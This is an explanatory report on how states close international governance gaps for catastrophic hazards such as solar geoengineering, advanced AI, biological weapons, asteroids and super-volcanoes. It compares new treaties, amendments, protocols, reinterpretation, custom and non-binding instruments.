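# Closing governance gaps for catastrophic hazards: choosing between a new treaty and amending an existing one

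## What a governance gap is and which legal instruments can close it

States control dangerous activities across borders mainly by treaty, but some activities that could cause global harm have no treaty or only an inadequate one. No binding treaty governs the civilian deployment of aerosols in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth, which is a form of solar radiation management (SRM), also called solar geoengineering. No global treaty governs the development of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors.

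Governments can close such a gap by writing a new treaty or amending an existing one. The two routes differ in who takes part, who can block an agreement, and how many years it takes to become binding. Proposals often don't address this choice. Villalobos and Maas report in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most of the plans they reviewed for new international AI institutions did not analyze treaty design in detail.

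### Hazards, gaps and regime complexes

A hazard is an event, activity or technology that could directly cause a catastrophe. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey that dates from 2019, reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for any risk that could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. This cut-off is a convention among researchers, and treaty law does not depend on it.

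A governance gap exists when no international arrangement adequately performs a function needed to control a hazard. The function may be setting rules, monitoring, enforcement or response. A hazard can therefore have a treaty and still have a gap. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for verifying that states obey the ban. Conversely, asteroid impact has very little law of its own, but Rhodes and Kemp judged that space agencies and expert networks cover detection and warning reasonably well, and they found the weakness in preparing for an impact. Two analysts can agree on every fact about a hazard and still disagree about whether it has a gap, because they may differ on what counts as adequate.

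Few hazards fall to a single institution, but the involvement of several is poor evidence that any of them performs the missing function. A regime complex is the set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one international problem, and AI already had a crowded one in 2019. The UN's telecommunication agency hosted AI summits, an international standards body had a committee on AI, and a convention on conventional weapons could in principle have covered autonomous weapons. Yet Rhodes and Kemp found no international law that dealt directly with the development of the most advanced systems. Since then the Council of Europe, a regional organisation, has opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Villalobos and Maas place among the first binding instruments on AI.

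### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Conventions, covenants, protocols and agreements can therefore all be treaties, and according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* the title normally has no overriding legal effect. The Vienna Convention applies as a treaty only to states that have joined it. But much of it restates custom, which consists of rules that grow out of long practice and that states accept as binding, and those rules also apply to states that never joined.

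Representatives authorised by their governments negotiate the text of a treaty and then adopt it. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must agree to the text by default. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, or choose a different rule by the same majority. Negotiators may instead work by consensus, which lets any participating state block adoption by objecting. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige states to carry out the treaty's substance. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a manual for treaty drafters, lists the exceptions, such as clauses on ratification and entry into force, which apply at once because no state could join without them.

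Signature comes next and usually commits a state to very little. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), signing most multilateral treaties indicates only that a state intends to take steps towards joining. However, until the state ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs an instrument of ratification, and the government deposits it with the treaty's official custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. A country's constitution may require a vote in parliament first, but that vote alone does not bind the country internationally. States that did not sign the treaty can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect in a single step. Treaties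 generally set no deadline for ratification, so a state can sign one and leave it unratified indefinitely.

Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone. It begins to bind when it enters into force, and its text normally sets the condition for that. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications or equivalent acts and then a waiting period. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can hold it up. If a treaty has no such clause, it enters into force by default once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. A state becomes a party only when it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. The Vienna Convention was adopted by a conference in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

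States that want to act quickly can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. This is a weak commitment because a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party.

### No obligation without consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. *Article 34*, a chapter of legal commentary, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. An outside state can accept an obligation expressly in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law and bind all states, as happened with the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war. This depends on the practice and acceptance of states, so its timing cannot be planned.

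Because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, control of a catastrophic hazard depends on the pivotal states, those in which the dangerous activity takes place or under whose authority it happens. A treaty with 150 parties would do little to control the activity if the pivotal states stayed out. Drafters can address this by making entry into force conditional on those states joining. For example, the International Cocoa Agreement of 2010 could enter into force provisionally only if its members included at least five exporting countries with 80% of listed exports and importing countries with at least 60% of imports. A similar clause in a treaty on a catastrophic hazard would keep early joiners from being bound while the pivotal states stay out, but it would also give those states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

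A state can consent to only part of a treaty by attaching a reservation, which excludes or modifies the effect of certain provisions for that state. The reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and the treaty must not forbid it. Many treaties also let parties withdraw after giving notice.

### The ladder of responses

States have at least six ways to respond to a gap. The table orders them from the least legal change to the most.

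| Response | What changes in the law | Which states it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Read existing law to cover the hazard | Nothing in the text, only the understanding of it | The treaty's present parties |
| Adopt a non-binding instrument | No legal obligation | None |
| Change an annex | A technical list or schedule | Depends on the treaty; often every party that does not object |
| Amend the main text | The articles of the existing treaty | Normally only the parties that accept the amendment |
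| Add a protocol | A separate treaty joins the parent | States that join the protocol |
| Conclude a new treaty | A free-standing set of obligations | States that join the treaty |

The first response, interpreting the existing treaty, needs no new ratification. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. Parties can therefore agree that an old text covers a new technology, for example at a conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which they take decisions. The treaty's wording limits this approach, so a treaty about one activity cannot be interpreted to cover a different one just because the danger is similar.

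A non-binding instrument is a declaration, resolution or guideline that states adopt without legal obligation. States often call a text a "declaration" to show that they do not intend to bind themselves, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Such texts need no ratification, and international work on AI has relied heavily on them, including recommendations by the OECD and UNESCO and the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Their provisions can later gain legal force as custom, and the *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as an example. For a hazard that could cause a catastrophe within a few years, though, a declaration leaves any unwilling state legally free to continue the dangerous activity.

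Annex changes alter a treaty's technical lists or schedules by a simpler procedure than amending the main text. Some treaties use tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline, so a slow parliament no longer delays the change. The *Treaty Handbook* also describes a stricter variant, in which a single objection blocks the change for every party. Both variants help only if the treaty already has a list to which the new hazard could plausibly be added.

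An amendment changes the treaty's own articles, and parties normally have to ratify or accept it as they did the original. The number of acceptances required varies by treaty; the Kyoto Protocol on climate change requires three-quarters of its parties to accept. Under the default rules of the Vienna Convention, a party that does not accept the amendment stays bound by the old text, which also governs its dealings with the parties that did accept. Parties to the same treaty can therefore have different duties. Some treaties avoid this with a clause that makes an amendment binding on all parties once it is in force. A smaller group of parties can also modify a treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not prohibit the change and that the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor undercuts the treaty's purpose.

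A protocol is a separate treaty attached to a parent treaty, with its own parties and its own entry into force. Willing states can use one to go further than the rest without forcing a vote on the parent text. States can also negotiate a new standalone treaty, choosing its members, voting rule and institutions from scratch. One common form is the framework convention, which sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later protocols.

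### Why "new or amended" is a simplification

A protocol is legally a new treaty, which states must negotiate and ratify before it can enter into force, but it extends an old one politically and institutionally, usually by sharing the parent treaty's membership and meetings. It therefore does not fit the usual choice between a new treaty and an amendment. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, contains the actual controls on ozone-depleting substances but rests on a general convention of 1985. The term "protocol" also has other uses. States used one in 1946 simply to amend earlier narcotics treaties, while the 1967 refugee protocol supplemented a convention of 1951. Some extensions of existing treaties are not called protocols. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas, which met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025 according to the United Nations, is a separate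 treaty made under the Law of the Sea Convention.

An amendment can also resemble a new treaty. Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, an amendment is an agreement between the parties, and the ordinary rules on concluding treaties apply to it unless the treaty provides otherwise. Where a treaty has no amendment procedure, the parties may negotiate another treaty that changes the first. An amendment that needs a hundred ratifications may take as long as a new treaty with the same threshold.

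It is more useful to compare particular instruments on four practical points: whether the pivotal states are already parties, whether one of them can block a change, whether a change binds parties that stay silent, and whether an existing body could monitor and enforce the new rule. Even an easily adopted amendment does badly on the first point if the pivotal states never joined the treaty. States can negotiate a new treaty outside a forum where one state blocks everything, but they still need that state's consent if it is pivotal.

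These comparisons depend on earlier steps, so the order of work matters. An analyst first has to diagnose the gap by finding out which function is missing and where the hazardous activity takes place. The analyst then tests existing law, because a treaty that already covers the hazard on a fair reading may need better enforcement rather than new text. If existing law falls short, the analyst has to learn what each route requires and how past attempts have fared. Only then can the analyst choose between the routes on evidence and apply the choice to a particular hazard. SRM and advanced AI need separate answers at that last stage because the activities, pivotal states and available treaties differ.

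## Establishing that a gap exists and of what kind

A governance gap is an absence, so a claim that a hazard has one is only as reliable as the search behind it. The broadest search to date is probably the 2019 survey by Rhodes and Kemp for the Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes international cooperation against catastrophic risks. An anthology republished the survey in 2024, and later reviews draw on it.

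### How Rhodes and Kemp mapped the gaps

The survey covers eight hazards: AI, asteroid impact, climate change, solar geoengineering, nuclear warfare, super-volcanic eruption, unknown risks, and a combined entry for pandemics, biological warfare and chemical warfare. It also covers two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, which leave societies more vulnerable but threaten humanity less directly. Rhodes and Kemp chose the drivers from a list of conditions that contributed to the collapse of earlier civilisations.

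For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp drew a map of the regime complex, which they meant to be representative rather than complete. The maps include treaties, intergovernmental organisations, expert networks and civil society groups, because in some areas the last two do most of the governing. They then summarised in a short table what existing arrangements cover, where the gaps are, and which issues need attention. In the table on nuclear war, for instance, they credit many treaties with some success in cutting arsenals and limiting the spread of weapons. They place the biggest gaps in preparing for the aftermath of a war, and they call for continued pressure on nuclear-armed states to disarm. A closing chart grades all the areas with red icons, which are larger where the gap is more serious and pressing.

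Nuclear weapons, biological and chemical weapons, pandemics and climate change each have a cluster of dedicated rules, but Rhodes and Kemp often doubted that the rules worked, mainly because the institutions lacked clear means of enforcing them. For AI, asteroids, solar geoengineering, super-volcanoes, unknown risks, inequality and much of ecological collapse, they found more gaps than effective policy. They also found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks or look ahead for new ones.

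Even the well-regulated areas tended to lack arrangements for the worst outcomes. Climate institutions had no mechanism for responding quickly to an approaching tipping point, a threshold beyond which a natural system shifts, perhaps irreversibly, into a new state. Nuclear treaties aimed to prevent war and hardly addressed the famine that could follow one. The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction worked mainly on natural disasters well below the catastrophic scale.

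Rhodes and Kemp recommended five steps. They wanted researchers and governments to look for instruments that could address several risks at once, to study how drivers and hazards interact, and to examine where work on one risk might hamper work on another. They wanted the UN to build up its capacity for foresight and coordination. They also proposed exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would rapidly step up action once early warning signs of catastrophic change appeared. Only this last step is plainly a proposal for new law. Their survey identified gaps, but they did not work out whether such a treaty should stand alone or attach to an existing one.

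It also describes the situation in 2019, so anyone using it now should check each entry for changes since then.

### What earlier and later studies add

Few people had attempted such a mapping before. Rhodes and Kemp mention Grant Wilson's 2013 article on controlling risks from emerging technologies through international law, and Reinmar Nindler's 2019 article on the UN's ability to manage existential risks, with a focus on AI. In their view, such studies looked at broad structures and scenarios and did not systematically check what existing arrangements covered for each hazard. Rhodes and Kemp were presenting their own work as an advance, but their mapping did add a hazard-by-hazard inventory that others can check.

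Later work has added fairly little to the inventory. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review of the field for the UN disaster office and the International Science Council, reports that governance still proceeds hazard by hazard and that institutions may not recognise that a problem within their remit could become catastrophic. Its list of remaining gaps comes largely from Rhodes and Kemp, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. The review is more useful for its accounts of how arrangements performed in practice, including during Covid-19 and a recent asteroid alert. It also collects explanations for why gaps persist: some risks are newly recognised, decision-makers have little incentive to act on distant ones, and people who have survived a danger so far tend to assume they will keep surviving it.

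*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, covers five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. In the climate chapter, the Global Challenges Foundation finds that national pledges remain far below what the science requires, and that governments still handle climate policy separately from energy, food and finance. An accompanying essay by the governance researcher Manjana Milkoreit argues that climate institutions are poorly suited to tipping points because they assume change is gradual and reversible. Rhodes and Kemp had identified much the same gap six years earlier.

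The 2026 report has no chapter on volcanoes or solar geoengineering, and its AI chapters cover only military decisions. A hazard's absence from such a report is not evidence that the hazard is well governed.

### A procedure for a single hazard

An analyst studying one hazard can be more precise than a survey of ten areas. The analyst starts with how the hazard would cause a catastrophe, because this shows which functions are needed. Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme by Avin and colleagues (2018) that divides a catastrophe into three parts: a failure to prevent or mitigate it, a mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and a critical system that breaks down. For a large asteroid, these might be the inability to deflect it, a dust cloud that blocks sunlight, and the failure of food production. An institution could intervene at each of these points.

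For hazards that people create, the functions usually include the following:

- prohibiting the dangerous activity, or licensing it under conditions;
- monitoring, so that someone notices the activity or its early effects;
- verifying that states do what they have promised;
- enforcing the rule when a state breaks it;
- responding if the catastrophe begins anyway.

The analyst then lists every instrument that might perform each function, including non-binding ones and expert networks. For each function, the analyst establishes whether a rule or mandate exists, whether it covers the pivotal states, whether anyone checks compliance, and whether it has worked when needed. The table below does this for a deliberate attack with a biological weapon, using information from Rhodes and Kemp and from Sundaram and Mani.

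| Function | Main instruments | Rule or mandate | Pivotal states | Checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Biological Weapons Convention; 1925 Geneva Protocol | Yes | The ban on use binds every state as custom; the ban on development and stockpiling binds only parties | None | The norm was still strong in 2019, with some concern about erosion |
| Monitor | International Health Regulations; disease surveillance networks | Yes | Members of the World Health Organization | Voluntary evaluations | Many countries applied the Regulations only in part during Covid-19 |
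| Verify | A UN mechanism for investigating alleged use | For use only, not for development or stockpiling | No party has to accept routine inspections | Not applicable | Talks on a full verification system failed in the early 2000s |
| Enforce | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Yes | Permanent members can veto action | The Council can vote for an investigation | Russia complained in 2022; the Council rejected its draft resolution |
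| Respond | The Convention's article on assistance; the health agencies | In very general terms | Parties to the Convention | None in the Convention | Largely untested for a deliberate attack |

The prohibition is the strongest part of the Biological Weapons Convention, so a new treaty banning biological weapons again would add little. The Convention is weaker on verification and enforcement. In 2022, for example, Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking it, called a formal consultation that ended without consensus, and then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Sundaram and Mani write that the request failed largely for lack of evidence. Regular inspections might have produced evidence either way, and states could in principle establish them through a protocol or an amendment.

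The column on pivotal states is also the hardest to fill in for biological weapons, because laboratories use the same equipment and materials for medicine as for weapons, so a great many countries could be pivotal. Where a hazard depends on rare facilities or expensive equipment, an analyst can name the pivotal states and check whether each one is a party.

### Five kinds of gap

A completed table usually shows one or more of five kinds of gap. These require different remedies, and some do not require new treaty text.

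Sometimes no rule exists, as Rhodes and Kemp found for the development of advanced AI. States that want a binding rule have to write one, though they might be able to add it to an existing treaty.

Sometimes a rule exists but has the wrong scope. For example, a 1976 convention forbids only hostile uses of environmental modification, so it does not cover civilian SRM. The Paris Agreement has a subtler scope problem. Rhodes and Kemp argue that the only binding duty it added was to submit a pledge every five years. Each state decides how ambitious its pledge will be, so it can comply fully and still do far too little. If the existing scope is close to what is needed, parties may be able to widen it by interpretation or amendment.

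A sound rule can also fail because pivotal states are not parties to the treaty. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. Rewriting the text would not change this unless the new text gave those states a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol gave states a reason by restricting trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members, and Rhodes and Kemp credit much of its success to that restriction and to its enforcement mechanism.

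Verification or enforcement may be absent even when the right states have joined, and comparing only what treaties prohibit would not reveal this. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons both ban the hostile use of a whole field of science. In 2019 the chemical weapons convention had an organisation with about 500 staff, an annual budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections, while the biological weapons convention had a support unit of three people and no inspections.

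In the remaining kind of gap, no body has a mandate to act, as with volcanic risk. This is often the easiest gap to close, because the members of an existing organisation can frequently give it a new task by a decision that needs no ratification. But Rhodes and Kemp note that intergovernmental bodies are generally short of resources already, so a mandate without a budget may change very little.

One hazard can have several of these gaps at once, so the diagnosis should identify which function is lacking rather than judge the governance of the hazard as a whole. For example, others can test the claim that no body can verify the ban on biological weapons, but not the claim that biological weapons are poorly governed.

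### Asteroids and super-volcanoes compared

Asteroid impacts and super-volcanic eruptions make a good test of the procedure because their worst effects are similar. Either could throw enough material into the atmosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests for a time. Rhodes and Kemp put the threshold for direct global cooling at asteroids more than a kilometre across, but say that those between 140 metres and a kilometre could cause a global catastrophe indirectly. Smaller asteroids do local damage, though one of 50 to 140 metres could destroy a city if it struck land, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025).

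Nobody causes either event, so there is no activity to prohibit and no violator to punish. The remaining functions are prevention, monitoring, coordination, and preparation for the consequences.

| Function | Asteroid impact | Super-volcanic eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Space agencies have begun testing deflection; a mission in 2022 changed an asteroid's path | No known means |
| Monitor and warn | An international warning network, with an agreed threshold for alerts | Observatory networks, but some volcanoes lack adequate monitoring and there is no standard system of alert levels |
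| Share data | Strong emphasis on openness | A major database allows a two-year delay before the release of new data |
| Coordinate | A UN committee on outer space, and an advisory group of space agencies with a UN secretariat | No global organisation with a mandate |
| Prepare and respond | Mostly general disaster arrangements | Mostly general disaster arrangements |

The entries on volcanoes date from 2019. Those on asteroids are more recent and include an actual alert. In late 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, which for a time appeared to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, above the threshold at which the International Asteroid Warning Network acts. The network met, shared information with governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025. This is good evidence that the warning function works, but not that the world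 could cope with an impact. The asteroid was also far smaller than the kilometre-wide objects that could cool the whole planet.

None of these asteroid arrangements required a new treaty. After simulation exercises exposed poor international coordination, the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space recommended better arrangements in 2013, which led to the warning network and the advisory group that plans deflection missions. The system has weaknesses that a treaty might have avoided. It depends heavily on national agencies, especially NASA, and Rhodes and Kemp worried about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. The advisory group acquired a permanent UN secretariat partly for that reason. Existing law can also be an obstacle, and Sundaram and Mani report that the field consults legal experts about rules that might forbid using some deflection devices in space.

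Volcanoes are a more neglected hazard than asteroids, and probably a more likely one. Rhodes and Kemp give estimates of about one super-eruption every 17,000 years and one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years. Yet a scientific association and its networks do the main international work on volcanoes. One of those networks linked 80 observatories in 33 countries. Nine advisory centres track volcanic ash, but they serve aviation. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, mentioned super-eruptions in the overview of its geological hazards programme, but Rhodes and Kemp found no work on them in the programme itself.

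Most of the gaps for volcanoes could be closed without a treaty. An existing agency could adopt standard alert levels, a funder could pay for instruments on unmonitored volcanoes, and observatories could agree to release their data sooner. The case for a binding treaty is also weaker for volcanoes than for weapons or SRM. No state gains by concealing an eruption the way it might by concealing a weapons programme, and a warning system is still useful if some countries do not join, as long as someone monitors the volcanoes on their territory.

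The argument is less convincing for the aftermath of the eruption. If harvests failed across the world, governments would have strong reasons to keep food at home, and voluntary promises to share it might not last. Rhodes and Kemp observed a similar tendency in the 2009 influenza outbreak, when states put protecting their own populations ahead of an effective global response. A binding agreement on emergency food trade might therefore be worth having. The same rules would serve after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, so the agreement would not need to be specific to volcanoes. An analyst who examined only one of these hazards could easily propose too narrow a treaty.

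### How the method can mislead

Counting instruments overstates how well a hazard is covered. By 2019 climate change had a framework convention, two further agreements under it, a dedicated fund, a scientific panel and many supporting initiatives, but the estimates that Rhodes and Kemp cite still put warming at between 2 and 4.9°C by 2100. The ozone layer, with two main treaties, was beginning to recover. None of the roughly 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements provided an overall framework for nitrogen pollution.

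Covid-19 was an unplanned test of the method. Rhodes and Kemp's report appeared in January 2020, just as the pandemic was starting. They had rated the breadth of coverage for biological risks as good, but had warned that many national health systems could not contain a serious outbreak. According to Sundaram and Mani, governments then managed the crisis largely on their own, with very little coordination. The list of institutions would have been a poor guide to how the world would cope, and the evidence on past performance a much better one, so an analyst short of time should fill in the last column of the table first.

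Looking only for binding law causes the opposite error. In their summary, Rhodes and Kemp include asteroid impact among the areas where the legal landscape has more gaps than effective policy, yet they judged asteroid detection and warning favourably. Both statements are defensible because the first is about law and the second is about functions, but a reader who saw only the summary would conclude that asteroids needed a treaty. Arrangements that leave no public record are even harder to assess. Rhodes and Kemp could not determine how much information intelligence agencies share about emerging risks, so some apparent gaps in monitoring may be smaller than they look.

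The grading depends on each analyst's view of what counts as adequate. Rhodes and Kemp acknowledge that researchers need more information before they can say whether gaps in different areas can be compared, and on what basis. Their red icons are therefore better read as informed opinion than as a ranking of priorities.

The result also depends on how an analyst divides up the hazards. Rhodes and Kemp's chart would have looked different if they had not moved ecological collapse from the hazards to the drivers and merged pandemics with biological and chemical warfare. They also considered only super-eruptions when assessing volcanoes. Mani, Tzachor and Cole argued in a 2021 study, cited by Sundaram and Mani, that a smaller eruption could have global effects if it struck where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems converge. If they are right, more volcanoes need close monitoring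 than the 2019 survey implied, and the gap is wider.

Some safeguards take little effort. Two people can fill in the same table separately and discuss the cells where they disagree. Each cell should include its evidence and a date, so that someone else can correct a single entry without redoing the whole assessment. An analyst who marks a rule as missing should record which treaties they searched and how they interpreted them, because a treaty written for another purpose may cover the hazard.

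## Testing whether existing law can cover the hazard without a treaty change

A government that can bring a hazard under existing law avoids the years of ratification that a treaty change usually takes. It can argue that an existing treaty covers the hazard, rely on customary law, or ask an international body for a resolution or decision. These options take little effort, but each is least effective against a pivotal state that is determined to go ahead with the hazardous activity.

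### Reading an old treaty to cover a new hazard

Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, observes that treaties tend to freeze the law at the moment of their adoption. Interpretation can allow some change. Interpreters first apply Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which starts from the treaty's wording. Under Article 32, they can then turn to supplementary material, chiefly the drafting records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, to confirm the meaning they have reached or to settle it where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. This order helps those who want a treaty to cover a new technology. Drafting records almost never mention something that had not yet been invented, but that omission matters little if the treaty's wording is broad enough.

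The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, decided a case of this kind in 2009. An 1858 treaty let Costa Rica navigate Nicaragua's San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that commerce meant trade in goods, as it had in 1858. The Court held that it also included carrying paying tourists. It reasoned that when states use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, one can presume that they expected its meaning to change.

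*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) tested whether general wording has this effect on lawyers with a reason to argue the other way. In the experiment, 450 law students and practising lawyers with ties to American law schools wrote briefs in a contest with about $25,000 in prizes. They had to decide whether a fictional treaty that capped each country's "restricted" satellites covered a new satellite. Canfil varied whether the treaty's definition was specific or general, whether the satellite was an incremental advance or used an unfamiliar kind of orbit, and whether the client was a neutral registry or the government that had invented the satellite.

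Specific wording worked well for the incremental satellite but badly for the novel one, which participants were reluctant to restrict. They interpreted general wording restrictively for both. The client's interests hardly changed their conclusions, although lawyers advising the inventor argued more from its reputation and less from the text. The small effect of client interests probably overstates government lawyers' independence, since no minister could overrule or dismiss the contestants.

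Canfil distinguishes general wording from vague wording. A rule against "vehicles" in a park is general, and it plainly covers kinds of vehicle invented later. A rule against "disruptive machines" would be vague, because each side could interpret it differently.

### Banning by purpose

The conventions on biological and chemical weapons use general wording known as the general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans any biological agent or toxin, whatever its origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps types and amounts that fit that purpose. Neither definition depends on a list, so the biological weapons ban already covers a pathogen that a laboratory designs as a weapon next year, while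 leaving scientists free to keep the same pathogen in small quantities for vaccine research.

Canfil nevertheless presents the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case where specific wording failed. Its schedules, which list chemicals by structure, omitted novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. He argues that after an attacker used novichok against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, other states could not allege a breach. This seems inconsistent with the treaty. The schedules decide which chemicals states must routinely declare and open to inspection, but the general-purpose criterion already made any nerve agent held for poisoning people a chemical weapon. The British government did accuse Russia of breaching the convention. The omission still weakened verification, because inspectors had no routine way of looking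 for an unlisted agent. The parties later added novichok agents to the schedules through an annex change.

Canfil's contrasting case, the Geneva Protocol, is stronger. The Protocol has fewer than 350 words and bans the wartime use of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases and all analogous materials. In 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using new and more potent tear gases in combat. Many governments read the Protocol as covering these gases, although Canfil finds little evidence that its negotiators had mentioned tear gas. The United States, which had not yet ratified the Protocol, came under pressure to accept this reading. When it joined in 1975, it renounced most first use of riot-control agents in war, but only as national policy, and maintained that the Protocol did not cover them. The general wording therefore influenced its conduct more than its legal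 position.

A ban based on purpose is difficult to apply without inspections, because someone has to prove intent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of security agreements as possible models for AI, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has struggled with advances in synthetic biology. A ban of this kind also covers only hostile purposes. A state that sprays aerosols to cool the climate has a peaceful purpose, and so does a company that builds a dangerous AI system to sell. Even a very general weapons ban could not fairly be read to cover either activity.

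### When the parties disagree about the reading

A reading of a treaty that all the parties accept can be nearly as good as an amendment, but it is hard to get them all to agree. The 1946 whaling convention lets a party issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan used such permits to catch whales in the Antarctic despite a moratorium on commercial whaling. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice and, with New Zealand's support, argued for a narrow reading of the exception, based partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the convention's decision-making body.

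In its 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the Court rejected that use of the resolutions. The Commission had adopted many of them without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they were neither a later agreement on interpretation nor practice that established one. The Court did accept that recommendations adopted by consensus or unanimously can be relevant to interpretation, and that Japan had to give the Commission's recommendations due regard.

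Australia still won, by twelve votes to four. The judges found that the design of Japan's programme was not reasonable in relation to its scientific aims. Japan started a new research programme in 2015 and left the convention in 2019.

The Court gave much more weight to the parties' later decisions in its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations regarding climate change. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Drawing on later decisions that the parties had adopted by consensus, the Court treated 1.5°C as their agreed primary goal. A consensus decision can thus change a treaty's meaning without any ratification, but a majority cannot impose its reading on a party that voted against it. This approach therefore depends on whether the pivotal states would join the consensus.

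### The customary duty to prevent harm

Customary international law can bind states that have not joined the relevant treaty. Its most useful rule here requires a state to prevent activities within its territory or control from causing significant harm to the environment of other states or of areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. Lawyers usually trace this rule to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged farmland in the United States.

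The duty is one of due diligence, so a state must take the measures that others can reasonably expect of it, but it does not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. If an activity may cause significant cross-border harm, the state must assess the impact beforehand. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed draft articles on the subject in 2001. They expressly cover risks with a low probability of disastrous harm, which include many catastrophic hazards, but states have never turned the draft into a treaty.

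The 2025 advisory opinion strengthened this duty. The Court held that the duty protects the climate system as a whole and applies alongside the climate treaties. It also held that states must meet a stringent standard of diligence, which includes regulating private companies. States owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can invoke a breach without showing damage to itself. A state outside the climate treaties that does not cooperate with the parties bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law. The opinion is not binding, and it concerned greenhouse gas emissions, but lawyers will probably try to extend its reasoning to other activities that threaten the climate system.

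Even a strengthened duty does not create a body to check that states obey it. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal also ordered monitoring and emission controls at the smelter, which it could do because both governments had agreed to arbitrate. Without such an agreement, a complaining state has to discover the activity, show that the other state's precautions were inadequate, and find a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have consented, and of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom accepts its general jurisdiction. In 1973 the Court issued an interim order that France should avoid nuclear tests that caused fallout on Australian territory. France disputed the Court's jurisdiction and continued testing in the atmosphere that year and the next.

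The usual remedies for a breach are to stop it and repair the damage. These may be adequate for a polluted river, but compensation is worth very little when the harm is global and irreversible. In such cases, the duty helps only if someone can detect the growing danger and intervene in time. That requires a monitor with a right of access, which states must agree to create.

Trachtman (2014), in *Reports of the Death of Treaty Are Premature*, is more dismissive of custom, arguing that it is a dying source of law. According to Opinio Juris' *Customary International Law is Obsolete* (2014), a blog post on his research, states had codified all but 13 of the 300 customary rules he examined, in treaties or elsewhere. The count is good evidence that states prefer to write down important rules, but weaker evidence that custom no longer matters, since a customary rule can still apply after states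 put it into a treaty.

### Resolutions, decisions and the Security Council

Principles adopted by the UN General Assembly address all member states but do not bind them. They work best when states already want to coordinate and need an agreed standard. They can also provide the basis for a later treaty. Much of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, came from the Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space.

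A treaty's conference of the parties can often request reports, set up expert groups and give the secretariat new tasks. But its decisions normally bind the parties only where the treaty gives it that power, as many treaties do for changes to annexes. Other decisions, including those on geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity, are mainly political commitments, unless they record an agreed interpretation.

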